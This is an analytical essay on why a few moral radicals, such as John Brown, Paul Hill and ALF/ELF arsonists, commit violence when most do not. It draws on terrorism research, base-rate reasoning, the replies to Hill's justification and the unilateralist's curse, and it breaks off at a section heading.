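# Moral radicals who turned conviction into harmful direct action

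## What a moral radical is and how rarely conviction leads to harm

A moral radical is a person whose moral beliefs demand far more change than the surrounding society accepts. Examples include American abolitionists of the 1830s and people today who think that killing a pig is as grave as killing a child. Most moral radicals argue, vote, march or change what they eat, and never harm anyone. A few have burned buildings, sent bombs or killed, and have said that morality required it. Psychologists, criminologists and historians have studied those few mostly in research on terrorism. They keep returning to the question of why only one person may pick up a weapon among thousands who hold the same belief with apparently the same sincerity.

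In protest movements, direct action means pursuing an aim at once and in person, without going through law or persuasion. Much of it, such as a sit-in, is harmless. *Harmful direct action* destroys property or hurts people to achieve a moral aim. It often starts from a *revisionary moral conclusion*, a view that someone reaches by moral reasoning and that contradicts common moral judgement. One example is the view that it is wrong to have children. Another is the view that a private citizen may kill a doctor who performs abortions, which most opponents of abortion reject. Revisionary conclusions can be true. The claim that no human being may own another once contradicted common judgement in much of the world.

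A *brake* is anything that keeps a person or group from doing harm that their beliefs seem to permit. Examples are fear of prison, having a small child at home, and suspecting that a bomb would set the cause back ten years. Members of a movement can also act as brakes on one another by arguing against violence or refusing to take part in it.

Terrorism researchers also distinguish radicalism from extremism. In *Non-Involvement in Terrorist Violence*, Schuurman (2020) uses "radicalism" for views that demand far-reaching change but whose holders usually pursue it peacefully, and "extremism" for views that call for revolution or openly advocate violence. A moral radical may be a radical or an extremist in this sense, so it helps to check which group a given study sampled.

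### Moral reasons and other motives

A man who burns down a slaughterhouse for the insurance money commits the same crime as a man who burns it down for the sake of the animals, but different things would make them stop. The first would stop if he could get the money another way, and the second if he came to think that the animals did not suffer or that the fire would save none of them. Someone seeking private revenge wants to punish a particular enemy for a particular injury, and would not act over the same injury to a stranger. People who act from group hatred choose victims for their race, religion or other group identity, while a moral radical who turns violent usually chooses them for what they do or for what stopping them would prevent.

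Real cases are rarely so easy to classify. Racist killers commonly say they are defending their people, which is a moral claim, though a false one. Revenge has a moral side too. In *The ABC Model*, McCauley (2020) refuses to call vengeance an ideology but grants that an eye for an eye is often a moral norm.

People can also adopt radical beliefs after they become involved in political violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) list several ways into such violence that require no radical ideas. Some people follow a friend or lover who has already joined. Others want risk and status, have lost their old social ties and take up with whoever is there, or become involved gradually through a series of small favours. These people may later adopt the doctrine and sincerely name it as the reason they joined. A manifesto is therefore poor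 evidence of why its author first got involved, but decent evidence of how the author justified continuing.

A workable test is whether the person would have acted without the moral reasoning. For many attackers, nobody can answer that with confidence.

### The main cases

People who took harmful direct action for moral reasons, or at least gave moral reasons for it, have varied widely in their causes and in how much harm they did.

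| Who | When | Cause | Harm done | Organised or alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Brown and followers | 1856–1859 | Ending slavery in the United States | Five settlers killed in Kansas; further deaths in the raid on Harpers Ferry, Virginia | Small armed band |
| Georg Elser | 1939 | Stopping Hitler and the war | Eight people killed by a bomb in Munich, after Hitler had left | Alone |
| Animal Liberation Front and offshoots, Britain | From 1976 | Ending the use of animals | Laboratory raids and arson; bombs from some offshoots, with injuries | Loose cells |
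| Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | 1978–1995 | Ending industrial technology | Three people killed, 23 injured | Alone |
| Paul Hill | 1994 | Ending abortion | A doctor and his escort killed, one person wounded | Alone |
| "The Family", a cell in the western United States | Late 1990s to 2001 | Protecting animals and the environment | More than 20 arsons and bombings, no deaths | Closed cell |
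| Clayton Waagner | 2001 | Ending abortion | Clinics shut by letters with fake anthrax | Alone |
| Guy Edward Bartkus | 2025 | Ending human procreation | Fertility clinic in California bombed; the bomber killed, four people injured | Alone at the scene |

Later judgments of these people vary as much as their causes. Munich named a square after Elser, and Florida executed Hill. But any such list includes only people who acted, so it can't show how often conviction leads to harm.

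### Opinion and action

McCauley and Moskalenko have done more than most to account for people who hold radical beliefs but do not act on them. In 2008 they drew radicalisation as a single pyramid, with sympathisers near the base and attackers at the top, which implied that attackers were simply the people with the strongest beliefs. McCauley now considers that one of their errors, and the two now propose separate pyramids for opinion and action.

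The opinion pyramid has people who do not care about the cause at its base. The next level is sympathisers, who believe in the cause but do not justify violence, followed by people who do justify it and, at the top, people who feel a personal moral obligation to take up violence themselves. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing to activists, who stay within the law, then radicals, who break it, and finally terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. "Radical" here describes what someone does, whereas a moral radical is defined by belief and can be at any level of the action pyramid, including the bottom. People skip levels in both directions on each pyramid, and a high place on one does not imply a high place on the other.

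The main evidence is a comparison between the number of people who hold radical views and the number who act on them. McCauley and Moskalenko cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. They estimate that this is about 50,000 adults in each country. The number who had taken part in jihadist violence was perhaps in the hundreds. They conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them, a figure that is often repeated.

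*QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021) repeats the calculation for the top of the opinion pyramid, the roughly 3% of US Muslims who agreed that jihad is a personal moral obligation. A count found fewer than 100 US Muslims linked to terrorism between 2016 and 2018. The paper puts the 3% at 75,000 people, but 3% of its starting figure of 2.15 million adults is 64,500. Even with the lower number, fewer than one in 600 acted.

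The inputs are rough. The cited poll had 211 respondents, so 3% is about six people, and some of them may have meant "jihad" as a spiritual struggle. But the gap would still be large if only 1% of US Muslims felt obliged to fight, because they would outnumber the people in the terrorism count by more than 200 to one.

The paper's other comparison is more dramatic but less convincing. In a poll of US adults, 17% agreed that Satan-worshipping elites who run a child sex ring are trying to control politics, a central belief of the QAnon conspiracy theory. That projects to 36 million people. By late February 2021, only 56 QAnon followers had committed an ideologically motivated crime, including those who broke into the US Capitol that January, or about one in 640,000. But agreeing that a wicked cabal exists is very different from thinking you must personally fight it, so most of the 36 million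 belong well below the top of the opinion pyramid. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about people who feel obliged to use force.

The link between attitude and action is weak outside terrorism too. McCauley and Moskalenko cite research on college students in which as many as 91% reported having had thoughts of killing someone. They also describe Humam al-Balawi, who praised jihad on the internet for months without acting on it. His opinions stayed the same, but he gained the opportunity to act when Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan as an agent. There he met militants who could give him a bomb, and he used it on a CIA base in Afghanistan.

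How rare action looks depends on what counts as action. The head counts above include only people whom the authorities or researchers identified for serious offences over a few years. In *Understanding Violent Radicalization and Conspiracy Belief in Dutch Youth Aged 16–25* (2025), which surveyed young people about their own past, 7.0% reported violent radical behaviour against property and 6.9% against people. Few of those acts can have come close to terrorism, and some respondents may have been boasting. Still, the survey suggests that the 99% figure holds for bombings and killings but not for smashed windows or punches at a demonstration.

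It is unclear whether the people with the strongest convictions are the most likely to break the law. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (2026) followed 1,427 supporters of climate action over 12 months. Moral conviction, meaning an attitude that people experience as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or custom, helped predict who intended to take part in lawful activism. But conviction and other standard predictors, such as anger, were weak or unreliable predictors of intentions to break the law or use violence. The best predictor of those intentions was a feeling that supporters of climate action had suffered more than its opponents. The study measured intentions rather than actions and covered only one cause, but its results cast doubt on the idea that conviction leads to violence once it is strong enough.

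### Arson and bombing by US environmental and animal-rights extremists

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, has produced a fairly full count of serious attacks by one family of moral radicals, environmental and animal rights extremists. Its report, *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights Extremists* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013), covers every known arson and bombing in the United States between 1995 and 2010 by people acting for the Earth Liberation Front or the Animal Liberation Front. Both are examples of leaderless resistance, in which small cells or individuals act under a shared name without central command.

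They found 239 incidents, 55% for environmental causes and 45% for animals. They classed 62% as bombings, which is misleading because they included any fire started with an incendiary device. Over 42% of all incidents did substantial or very substantial damage, but none killed anyone. The report gives no total for injuries, so it does not rule them out.

Private homes were the most common target, at 22.6%. They were typically houses in new developments, some still under construction. Meat and other food plants made up 15.1%, car and truck dealerships 14.2% and universities 11.3%. The two movements differed in what they targeted. Homes were 41.2% of the environmental targets and none of the animal-rights ones, while meat and food plants were 29.6% of the animal-rights targets and only 3.1% of the environmental ones. Beliefs seem to have guided these choices, since people who only wanted to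 burn something would be unlikely to divide up the targets like that. The "universities" category used by Chermak and colleagues includes attacks on individual professors who experimented on animals, so the targets were not always empty buildings.

Very few people are known to have carried out these attacks. Police made an arrest in only about a third of the incidents, and the courts convicted 59 people. Of these, 32 were linked to a single attack. Seven were linked to seven or more each, and together they account for 65 of the 147 pairings of a convicted person with an attack. The attacker had taken part in the movement's protests in only 6% of the 147 pairings. That figure may be too low, since the researchers worked from news reports, court files and other open sources, which will often leave out whether someone had joined a protest.

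Chermak and colleagues studied 59 convicted attackers and, by design, left out everyone who shared the attackers' beliefs but obeyed the law. Without a count of all believers, the data cannot show what share of them became attackers.

### The base-rate problem

The missing number matters because when attackers are rare, even a trait that is much more common among them is a poor predictor of who will attack. Suppose that 1 believer in 10,000 carries out an attack, and that researchers find a trait, such as a recent personal crisis, that 60% of attackers have but only 10% of other believers have. That would be a strong finding by the standards of social science, but only about 6 in 10,000 believers with the trait would carry out an attack.

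Take a million believers. A hundred of them are attackers, and 60 of those have the trait. Of the remaining 999,900, a tenth have it, which is 99,990 people. So 100,050 people have the trait and 60 of them will attack:

60 / (60 + 99,990) ≈ 0.0006

That is about 6 in 10,000. The trait multiplies the risk by six, but 9,994 out of 10,000 people who have it will still never attack anyone. A police force that watched everyone with the trait would be watching 100,050 people to catch 60, and would miss the 40 attackers who lack it. Even if every attacker had the trait, and still only 10% of the others, the risk would rise to only 10 in 10,000.

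A study that looks only at attackers is even less informative, because it can show that 60% of them had been through a crisis but not that only 10% of peaceful believers had. If the figure for peaceful believers were also 60%, a crisis would not help predict who attacks, and if it were 80%, a crisis would suggest a lower risk. In *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020), for example, money troubles and a death in the family were more common among ordinary members of the public than among lone attackers. Part of that gap may come from the method, since the public answered a questionnaire, while the information on attackers came from court records and press reports. Schuurman calls the general difficulty the specificity problem: many other members of a group share whatever researchers find in the backgrounds of the one or two who attack.

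Studies of attackers need a comparison group of people who held the same views but did not attack. Schuurman and Carthy (2023) made this comparison in *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence*, using 206 right-wing and jihadist extremists from Europe and North America who had all accepted terrorist violence in principle. Half had helped to plan, prepare or carry out an attack, and the rest had left extremism without doing so. A statistical model based on ten characteristics, including access to weapons and self-control, correctly classified 86% of the people it covered.

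The model sounds like a working detector only because the researchers made half of their sample attackers. Suppose its error rate was the same for attackers and non-attackers, and somebody applied it to a population with 1 attacker in 10,000. About 6 in 10,000 of the people it flagged would attack, the same as with the imaginary trait. Attackers may well be more common among committed extremists. If they were 1 in 100, which is roughly what the 99% figure implies, about 6 in 100 of the flagged people would attack.

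This kind of comparison is more useful for explaining violence than for predicting it. Of the attackers, 80% followed a group or movement that regarded terrorist violence as unequivocally legitimate, but so did 44% of those who never attacked. The gap was wider for belief that violence works, with 78% of the attackers following a group or movement that was sure it did, against 17% of the others. Access to weapons was also much more common among the attackers. Those who never attacked were more likely to be raising children and much more likely to be doing non-violent activism (67 of 103, against 26 of 103 attackers).

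Schuurman and Carthy had only secondary sources for 85 of the attackers but for 32 of those who did not attack. Many in the second group told their own stories and may have described themselves favorably, which could skew the comparison. Right-wing and jihadist extremists also may not resemble people who burn laboratories to protect animals. But if the pattern holds more widely, a great many people come to believe that violence would be right and never commit it.

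## The argument from a moral belief to an act of violence

People who do commit violence for a cause tend to defend it with much the same argument, whether the cause is animals, forests or the unborn. In full, the argument has seven premises:

1. Someone is committing a grave wrong.
2. The victims count fully, as much as anyone whom common morality already protects.
3. The wrong is happening now or is about to happen.
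4. Lawful means have failed.
5. This act would stop the wrong or reduce it.
6. The harm that the act does is proportionate to the harm that it prevents.
7. It falls to me to act.

The person concludes that they may carry out the act, or that they must.

Only some of the argument's premises are moral claims. That someone is committing a grave wrong, and that its victims count fully, are moral judgements, and moral radicals usually differ from other people on these. Whether the wrong is about to happen and whether the act would reduce it are factual questions, which a person with good morals can still get wrong. Whether lawful means have failed depends partly on what petitions and elections have achieved and partly on the moral question of how long a person ought to keep trying. To judge proportionality, the person has to predict the act's harms and benefits and then weigh them morally. "It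 falls to me" is a claim about authority, though many attackers seem to feel it as a moral duty.

Being right about a moral question does not make someone good at predicting the effects of violence. A person can think carefully about the moral status of pigs for twenty years and still have no idea how voters will react to an arson attack on a slaughterhouse.

People who use the argument must also assume, though they seldom say so, that no rule forbids the act outright. Someone who thinks deliberate killing is always wrong can accept all the claims about victims, failure and success and still refuse to kill.

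### Paul Hill's version

Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, gave an unusually complete version of this argument. On 29 July 1994, outside an abortion clinic in Pensacola, Florida, he shot and killed John Britton, a doctor who performed abortions there every Friday, and James Barrett, a 74-year-old volunteer who had driven Britton from the airport. He also shot Barrett's wife, June, who survived. When police arrested Hill, he said that at least no more babies would die there that day.

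Hill wanted a jury to hear that he had acted in defence of others. Florida law allowed anyone to use deadly force if they reasonably believed it necessary to prevent imminent death or great bodily harm "to himself or another". In his court brief, which the Regent University Law Review printed as *In Defense of Another* (1995), Hill argued that an unborn child was "another" because the statute did not specify "another person". He argued that the danger was imminent because Britton was a few feet from the clinic door with abortions scheduled for that day. He said pickets and blockades were not enough because they arguably "delay more deaths than they prevent", and that shooting Britton used no more force than Britton was about to use. The law normally expects people under attack to retreat if they safely can, but Hill argued that a fetus cannot. He also wrote that a private person may protect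 someone if the state will not.

Hill had adapted most of this from an article by Michael Hirsh, a law student who wrote it to defend Michael Griffin, who had shot another Pensacola abortion doctor, David Gunn, in March 1993. Hirsh considered the objection that allowing such a defence would encourage more shootings. He replied, "This simply will not happen," and called the killing of Gunn unique. The journal issue with his article came back from the printer the week after Hill's attack, and the editors reprinted it without the article. Hirsh had thought hard about the law and morality of such killings, but he badly misjudged what other people would do.

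The trial judge refused to allow the defence, and the jury convicted Hill after twenty minutes. In *Hill v. State* (1996), the Supreme Court of Florida upheld the judge's decision because the harm a defendant wants to prevent must be one the law recognises, and legal abortion was not. The judges wrote that ruling otherwise would be "an invitation for lawlessness". This settled the legal question by denying that abortion was a legal wrong, but it leaves open whether the argument works for someone who thinks, as Hill did, that abortion kills a child.

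### Abortion opponents who rejected the argument

Many people who shared that view had already told Hill he was wrong. After Gunn's death he went on Phil Donahue's talk show to defend killing abortion doctors as "justifiable homicide". According to Christianity Today's *Florida Shootings Stifle Pro-lifers* (1994), the elders of his church in Valparaiso, Florida, told him to stay off the programme and stop writing in defence of such killings. When he ignored them, they excommunicated him. The magazine describes the congregation as part of the Presbyterian Church in America, while Van Marter (2003), in *Executed Florida 'minister' wasn't PC(USA)*, calls it independent. Hill then set up a church in his home and gave communion to his family.

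In April 1994, three months before the attack, leaders of mainstream anti-abortion groups met in Chicago and tried to argue Hill out of his position. But around two dozen pastors and local activists had signed Hill's statement calling lethal force justifiable. On the day of the shootings, 14 anti-abortion organisations condemned them at a joint press conference. One group that had backed Hill, Advocates for Life Ministries, now said its position had been "philosophical in nature". It declined to judge the killing of Britton but said that killing Barrett was wrong.

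The fullest set of replies came that December, when the religious magazine *First Things* asked prominent abortion opponents to answer Hill's claim that any force legitimate in defence of a born child is legitimate in defence of an unborn one. None of the 16 replies in *Killing Abortionists*, by Alvare, Arkes and colleagues, denies that abortion is a grave wrong or that a fetus has full moral status. Almost all reject a later step in the argument.

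Several contributors said the killings would not work. Frederica Mathewes-Green pointed out that a woman who wants an abortion will find another doctor, and that "there will always be a taker". Francis Canavan, a Jesuit political scientist, thought such attacks save very few babies and set back efforts to persuade the public. Others said lawful means remained. Bernard Nathanson, a doctor who drew no moral distinction between the born and the unborn, noted that the courts, the legislatures and the streets were still open to Hill.

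The most common objection concerned authority. Terry Schlossberg of Presbyterians Pro-Life agreed with Hill that born and unborn children deserve consistent protection, but held that only governments may "take up the sword". Ronald Sider and Keith Pavlischek granted that Christians may sometimes join a revolution, but said that even a revolutionary must answer to some wider community, and Hill's own church had expelled him. Several critics, including Cardinal John O'Connor, appealed to an absolute rule that a person may use force to defend someone, even if the attacker dies as a result, but may not intend the death.

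Robert George replied with a parody in which he was "personally opposed to killing abortionists" but unwilling to impose that view on others. This mocked supporters of legal abortion but did not answer Hill's argument. Hadley Arkes, a professor of jurisprudence, came close to accepting the argument. He asked whether anyone would have called a band of Jews "religious zealots" for killing guards on their way to work at Auschwitz, and he said that Hill's killing and Britton's abortions were not on the same moral plane. Arkes held back mainly out of prudence, because he thought the public would take any endorsement as a licence for lawless killing, and he worried that he had already said too much.

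### Whether they could reject it consistently

Critics have long suspected that abortion opponents who condemn men like Hill do not quite believe what they say about abortion. First Things' *Baby Talk* (1995) drew that conclusion from the reaction to the shootings. In First Things' *March Letters* (1995), a reader told the symposium's contributors that Hill was "an extension of themselves". Kershnar has since argued in a book that people who permit defensive violence against those who kill innocents, and who believe that abortion doctors kill innocents, cannot consistently forbid defensive violence against those doctors. First Things' *Serpents, Doves, and Abortion* compares a person who shoots an abortion doctor with one who shoots a murderer loose in a maternity ward. Nearly everyone would praise the second person, which raises the question of why they would not praise the first.

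A fair way to test each reply is to put born children in place of the fetuses and see whether it still holds.

The objection that killing abortion doctors doesn't prevent abortions is easy to accept. Shooting the man threatening babies in the maternity ward ends the danger to them, whereas a patient whose doctor is killed can go to another one. That difference has nothing to do with the moral status of a fetus. But anyone who relies on it alone has to accept that the killing would be right if it did prevent abortions. *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?*, a Time essay published just after the shootings, suggested that it might, because fear could discourage the practice of abortion throughout America.

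The reply that lawful means remain is weaker. If doctors were legally killing over a million born children a year, few people would tell a bystander to write to Congress. Nathanson himself approved of the 1942 assassination of the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich because, he argued, the Nazis left no room for lawful protest. Rice and Tuskey (1995), in *The Legality and Morality of Using Deadly Force to Protect Unborn Children*, called the Pensacola killings wrong, at least as long as circumstances did not justify a rebellion, and recommended prayer and proclaiming the truth about abortion. But they also complained that the Supreme Court had closed off politics like the valve on a pressure cooker, and that Griffin and Hill were the explosion. It is hard to maintain both that politics is closed off and that the alternatives to violence are good enough.

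Replies about authority pass the test only if the people who make them apply them to born children too, and some do. The Christian writer Gary North, to whom Hill had sent his papers, replied in an open letter, *Gary North to Paul Hill* (1994), that the Bible lets a man kill in defence of his own household but gives him no general right to kill in defence of others. This is consistent, but it seems to mean that a passer-by may not shoot the man in the maternity ward. Most abortion opponents would not go that far. EWTN's *Can the Killing of Abortionists Be Justified?*, for instance, says that if the law treated the unborn child as a person, as it should, it would allow others to defend that child. On that view, the objection to private force rests on the present state of the law, which Hill thought he could disregard.

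Shooting the man in the maternity ward is also consistent with the rule against intending to kill, because a person can shoot only to stop him and be glad if he lives. Hill might have said the same about shooting Britton, but the prosecution had evidence that Hill had earlier said abortionists should be executed, which means killing them intentionally as punishment.

Some readers may distrust the maternity ward comparison. Verdict's *Why Pro-Life and Pro-Animal Violence Are Immoral* (2015), which rejects the same argument for both movements, offers one response to such cases: nobody should draw moral guidance from what people do in desperate situations, since starving people, for example, have eaten one another. That response seems too quick, because people still approve of the rescuer in the ward when they judge the case calmly and from a distance.

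So abortion opponents could reject Hill's conclusion without giving up their view of the fetus, but those who relied on predictions had to admit that killing would be right if the facts changed. A rule about authority or intention restrains violence more effectively because it does not depend on the would-be attacker's forecast, but whoever adopts it must obey it even when it stops them from saving someone.

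### The usual conditions for defending others

Law and ordinary morality generally allow force in defence of another person only if the threat is imminent and the force is necessary, is proportionate, and has a reasonable prospect of success. Suppose that Hill was right about the fetus.

Hill's argument is strongest on imminence. Since 1928, as noted in his brief, Florida courts had required only that the harm be "near at hand", and Britton had reached the clinic. Ann Scheidler objected in the First Things symposium that nobody could know what Britton would do that day, since some abortion doctors have walked in one morning and quit. But nobody can be certain that a man with a raised gun will fire it, either. Nathanson would have allowed lethal force if Hill had found Britton beginning an abortion, which differs from what happened by only minutes and a few rooms. A better objection is that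 Hill had bought the gun two days earlier. Private force is easiest to excuse when there is no time for anyone else to weigh in, and other people had been weighing in for more than a year.

Imminence also doesn't justify shooting the Barretts, because neither of them was about to perform an abortion. Hill's brief avoids this problem by calling the two dead men "the decedents" and attributing the planned abortions to both.

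The argument fails on necessity. Hill complained that blockades merely delay abortions, but killing a doctor whom another doctor can replace also merely delays them. His brief adds that lethal force was reasonable "even if a lesser amount of force might have been sufficient", because the threatened harm was so great. This replaces necessity with proportionality, but the Florida statute allowed deadly force only if the person reasonably believed it necessary.

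Proportionality is easy to satisfy if the count is narrow. North supposed that a local doctor might perform two, three or ten abortions in a day, and Hill killed two people and wounded a third. A proper count would include everything that followed the attack, so the result depends on whether the attack succeeded.

Hill claimed very little success. He asserted in his brief that the children due to die at Britton's hands "survived that day", and said only that he might produce evidence that at least one of them was later born. Meanwhile, Attorney General Janet Reno sent federal marshals to guard a dozen clinics around the clock. Two months before the attack, President Clinton had signed a law making it a federal crime to block a clinic's entrance, and Christianity Today counted the law among the consequences of Gunn's killing. None of this shows whether the number of abortions rose or fell,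 and neither Hill nor his critics offered figures.

Some Christians thought the prospect of success was irrelevant. *Murder in Pensacola*, a Christianity Today editorial on the killing of Gunn, said that Christians are called "not to be effective, but to be faithful". Someone who believes that does not need to predict the results of their actions, so they cannot talk themselves into a bombing through a bad prediction.

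### How confidence shrinks along the chain

Hill needed all of his premises to be true at once. People easily overlook how demanding this is, because each premise can seem fairly safe on its own.

Suppose someone is certain that a grave wrong is under way and 90% confident of each of the other six premises. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53

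A person who is 90% sure of each of the six steps should be only about 53% sure of the conclusion. At 80% per step, the figure is 0.8^6, or about 26%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the person would have to be more than 98% sure of each step. Few people have good reason to be that confident about how the public will react to a killing.

The premises of a real argument are not independent. For example, if the act would do a lot to reduce the wrong, it is also more likely to be proportionate. If six premises are each 90% likely, the probability that all six are true could be as high as 90%, if they are either all true or all false, or as low as 40%, if at most one can be false. The exact product therefore matters less than asking, at each step, how likely the premise is given that the earlier ones are true.

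### The reply from enormous stakes

Someone in Hill's position could accept all this and still go ahead. If enough lives are at stake, even a small chance of saving them may seem to justify killing someone. An act that is certain to kill one person but has a 26% chance of saving ten would save 2.6 lives on average. If a thousand lives are at stake, a 1% chance is enough to save ten on average. A person who believes that over a million children die every year can use this reasoning to justify almost anything.

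The calculation assumes that nothing further happens when the act fails. If failure, which happens 74% of the time, provokes a backlash that kills five people, the act causes 4.7 deaths on average (one directly and 3.7 through backlash) and saves only 2.6 lives.

Enormous stakes also make a backlash worse. North put the number of abortions in the United States at about a million and a half a year, so delaying a new ban by one week would mean almost 29,000 more deaths. On those figures, if Hill's attack had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of delaying a ban by a week, it caused about 29 deaths on average, more than the ten or so he could have hoped to prevent that morning. Hill could have replied that the attack also had some small chance of bringing a ban forward. The stakes would then be enormous on both sides, and the argument would depend on which chance was larger, which can't be determined from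 the size of the wrong.

Delay seems the better choice for a movement that has to win people over. Canavan argued that the anti-abortion cause depends on persuasion and that acts which horrify the public can only harm it. Nat Hentoff, a columnist who also contributed to the symposium, believed that the killings had already weakened the movement and led the state to give clinics more support. These are also forecasts, but they came from people who shared Hill's goal and had no wish to find fault with the cause. The Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, after decades of the lawful campaigning that Hill thought inadequate. He might have answered that tens of millions of abortions took place in the meantime.

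When the stakes are large, the argument also has no obvious stopping point. North told Hill that if he could shoot a local doctor to save a few lives, a more consistent follower could shoot the Supreme Court justices who had made millions of abortions legal, then the legislators, the police and the voters. Canavan noticed that the reasoning applies beyond abortion, and that a legal system that accepted it would have to accept it from animal rights activists and environmentalists too. An argument that can be used to justify so many killings, for so many incompatible causes, must be wrong in most of the cases where people use it, although this does not show which premise is false.

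If killing for a cause is very rarely justified, even a careful person who concludes that they must do it is probably mistaken. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 of the situations in which people consider such a killing calls for it, and that a careful person judges these situations correctly 95% of the time. Over 1,000 situations, this person will rightly conclude that they must kill about once and wrongly conclude it about 50 times, so when they reach that conclusion, they are about 98% likely to be mistaken. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar as long as justified killings are much rarer than errors of judgement. This is the base-rate problem applied to one's own reasoning. The estimate of the stakes comes from the same fallible judgement, so an attacker cannot treat it as more certain than the rest of the calculation.

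### The unilateralist's curse

A mistake that is rare in any one person becomes likely across a large movement. Take 1,000 people who each have an independent 0.2% chance of wrongly concluding that they must act. Each of them is 99.8% likely to avoid the mistake, but the chance that at least one makes it is

1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. With 100 people it would be 18%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied this problem in general form. They consider a group in which any member can take some step that affects everybody, and in which all members want only the common good. Each member estimates the value of the step, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the step is in fact harmful, each member has some probability *p* of overestimating it by enough to think it good. In a group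 of *N* members, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The chance that at least one member of a group takes a harmful step rises towards certainty as the group grows. In one worked example, the step is moderately harmful and each member has about a 16% chance of thinking it good. With four members, the chance that somebody goes ahead is already about half.

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards action. The group's average estimate may be quite accurate, but the person with the highest estimate goes ahead whatever the others think. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

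Better individual judgement helps less than one might hope. If the 1,000 people halved their error rate to 0.1%, the chance of at least one mistake would still be 63%. Each person would have to make a mistake less than about once in 9,500 times to bring that chance below 10%.

The chance of an actual attack would be lower than 86%, because most people who conclude that violence is right never commit it. Members of a movement also read the same pamphlets and listen to the same speakers, so their errors are correlated, as the errors of copies of one AI model might be. This makes it less likely that anyone goes wrong on a given occasion, but more likely that many go wrong together.

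Hill fits the model well because the people who condemned him largely agreed with him that abortion was wrong. They disagreed about whether killing a doctor would do any good and whether it was his place to do it, and his estimate of the good it would do was at the far end of the range. He could have noticed this, because the elders of his church and the leaders in Chicago had told him.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which a person who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They suggest members of the group can first share their evidence and reasoning, though disagreement often remains. Each member can also ask how good the action would seem, assuming everyone else has judged it bad, since only then does their own decision change the outcome. In one version of the model, a person alone should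 act on any estimate above zero, but each member of a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1, which is the size of a typical error.

A person can also defer to the law, to a majority vote, or to a guess at how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Hill could have kept believing that killing abortion doctors was right without shooting anyone. Advocates for Life Ministries described its own position in similar terms.

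An obvious objection to conformity is that it would also have stopped people who were right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now call progress began with dissidents acting alone, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* centres its reply on that concession. One might add John Brown and Georg Elser, whom many people later judged right. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action.

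Their other answer is to widen the vote. Ellsberg might have won if everyone affected by the leak had a say, not only the officials with access to the documents. But somebody then has to decide who counts as affected, and moral radicals disagree with everyone else about that. Hill would have demanded a vote for the fetuses. The abortion opponents who argued with him in Chicago might well have agreed, but they still wanted him to stop.

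## Two explanations of how people overcome the reluctance to harm

Most people find it deeply unpleasant to hurt someone, so a person who has concluded that they must kill usually still has to overcome this reluctance. Psychologists have two main explanations of how attackers do so. On the duty account, attackers feel that morality requires the violence, so their conscience motivates them to commit it. On the disengagement account, they still believe that killing is wrong in general, but they have found ways not to apply that belief to this killing.

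Which explanation is right matters to anyone trying to talk someone out of an attack. A reminder that the victim has children might stop an attacker who has avoided thinking about them, but it would probably have less effect on one who has already considered the children and decided that duty comes first.

### Violence as a duty

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai hold the broadest version of the duty account. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they argue that most people who hurt or kill others feel they ought to, usually because they want to put a relationship right. They call such violence "virtuous" because it feels right to the person doing it, and they do not claim that it is good. They list four kinds of motive: protecting the unity of a group, upholding a hierarchy, getting even, and giving people what they deserve. A father who beats a disobedient son may be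 upholding a hierarchy, and a gang member who shoots his friend's killer is getting even.

A theory this broad is hard to test. If getting even is a moral motive, nearly every grudge is moral, and moral radicals no longer differ much from people seeking private revenge. The theory also leaves unclear what relationship someone puts right by killing a stranger to protect a forest.

The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction more directly, by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. *The Dark Side of Morality* (Workman, Yoder and Decety, 2020) summarises her and her colleagues' findings. People with strong moral convictions tend to treat their view as a fact that holds for everyone. They expect others who learn the facts to agree, and they leave little room for compromise. Some may find disagreement so intolerable that they think violence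 against their opponents is justified. But moral conviction does not inherently push people towards violence. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of this research, points out that it can also motivate a commitment to justice and peaceful collective action.

Jeremy Ginges and Scott Atran study *sacred values*, which people refuse to trade for money or any other practical benefit. In 2007 they and their colleagues published experiments in which Israeli settlers and Palestinians judged imaginary peace deals that each required giving up something many participants held sacred, such as land. When the researchers added money to the deal, those participants became angrier and more supportive of violence. They became less so when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

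If attackers think this way, they may skip some steps in the argument Paul Hill used to defend killing an abortion doctor. Someone who holds unborn life sacred may find it shameful even to ask how many abortions a shooting would prevent. Workman and colleagues note that people's support for a war depends mainly on whether they think it is righteous, and much less on whether they think it will work.

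In Schuurman and Carthy's comparison of extremists, by contrast, attackers differed from non-attackers more in following movements that were sure violence works than in following movements that thought it legitimate. Perhaps a sense of duty is enough to make people approve of violence, while the few who commit it usually also expect it to work.

### Conscience switched off

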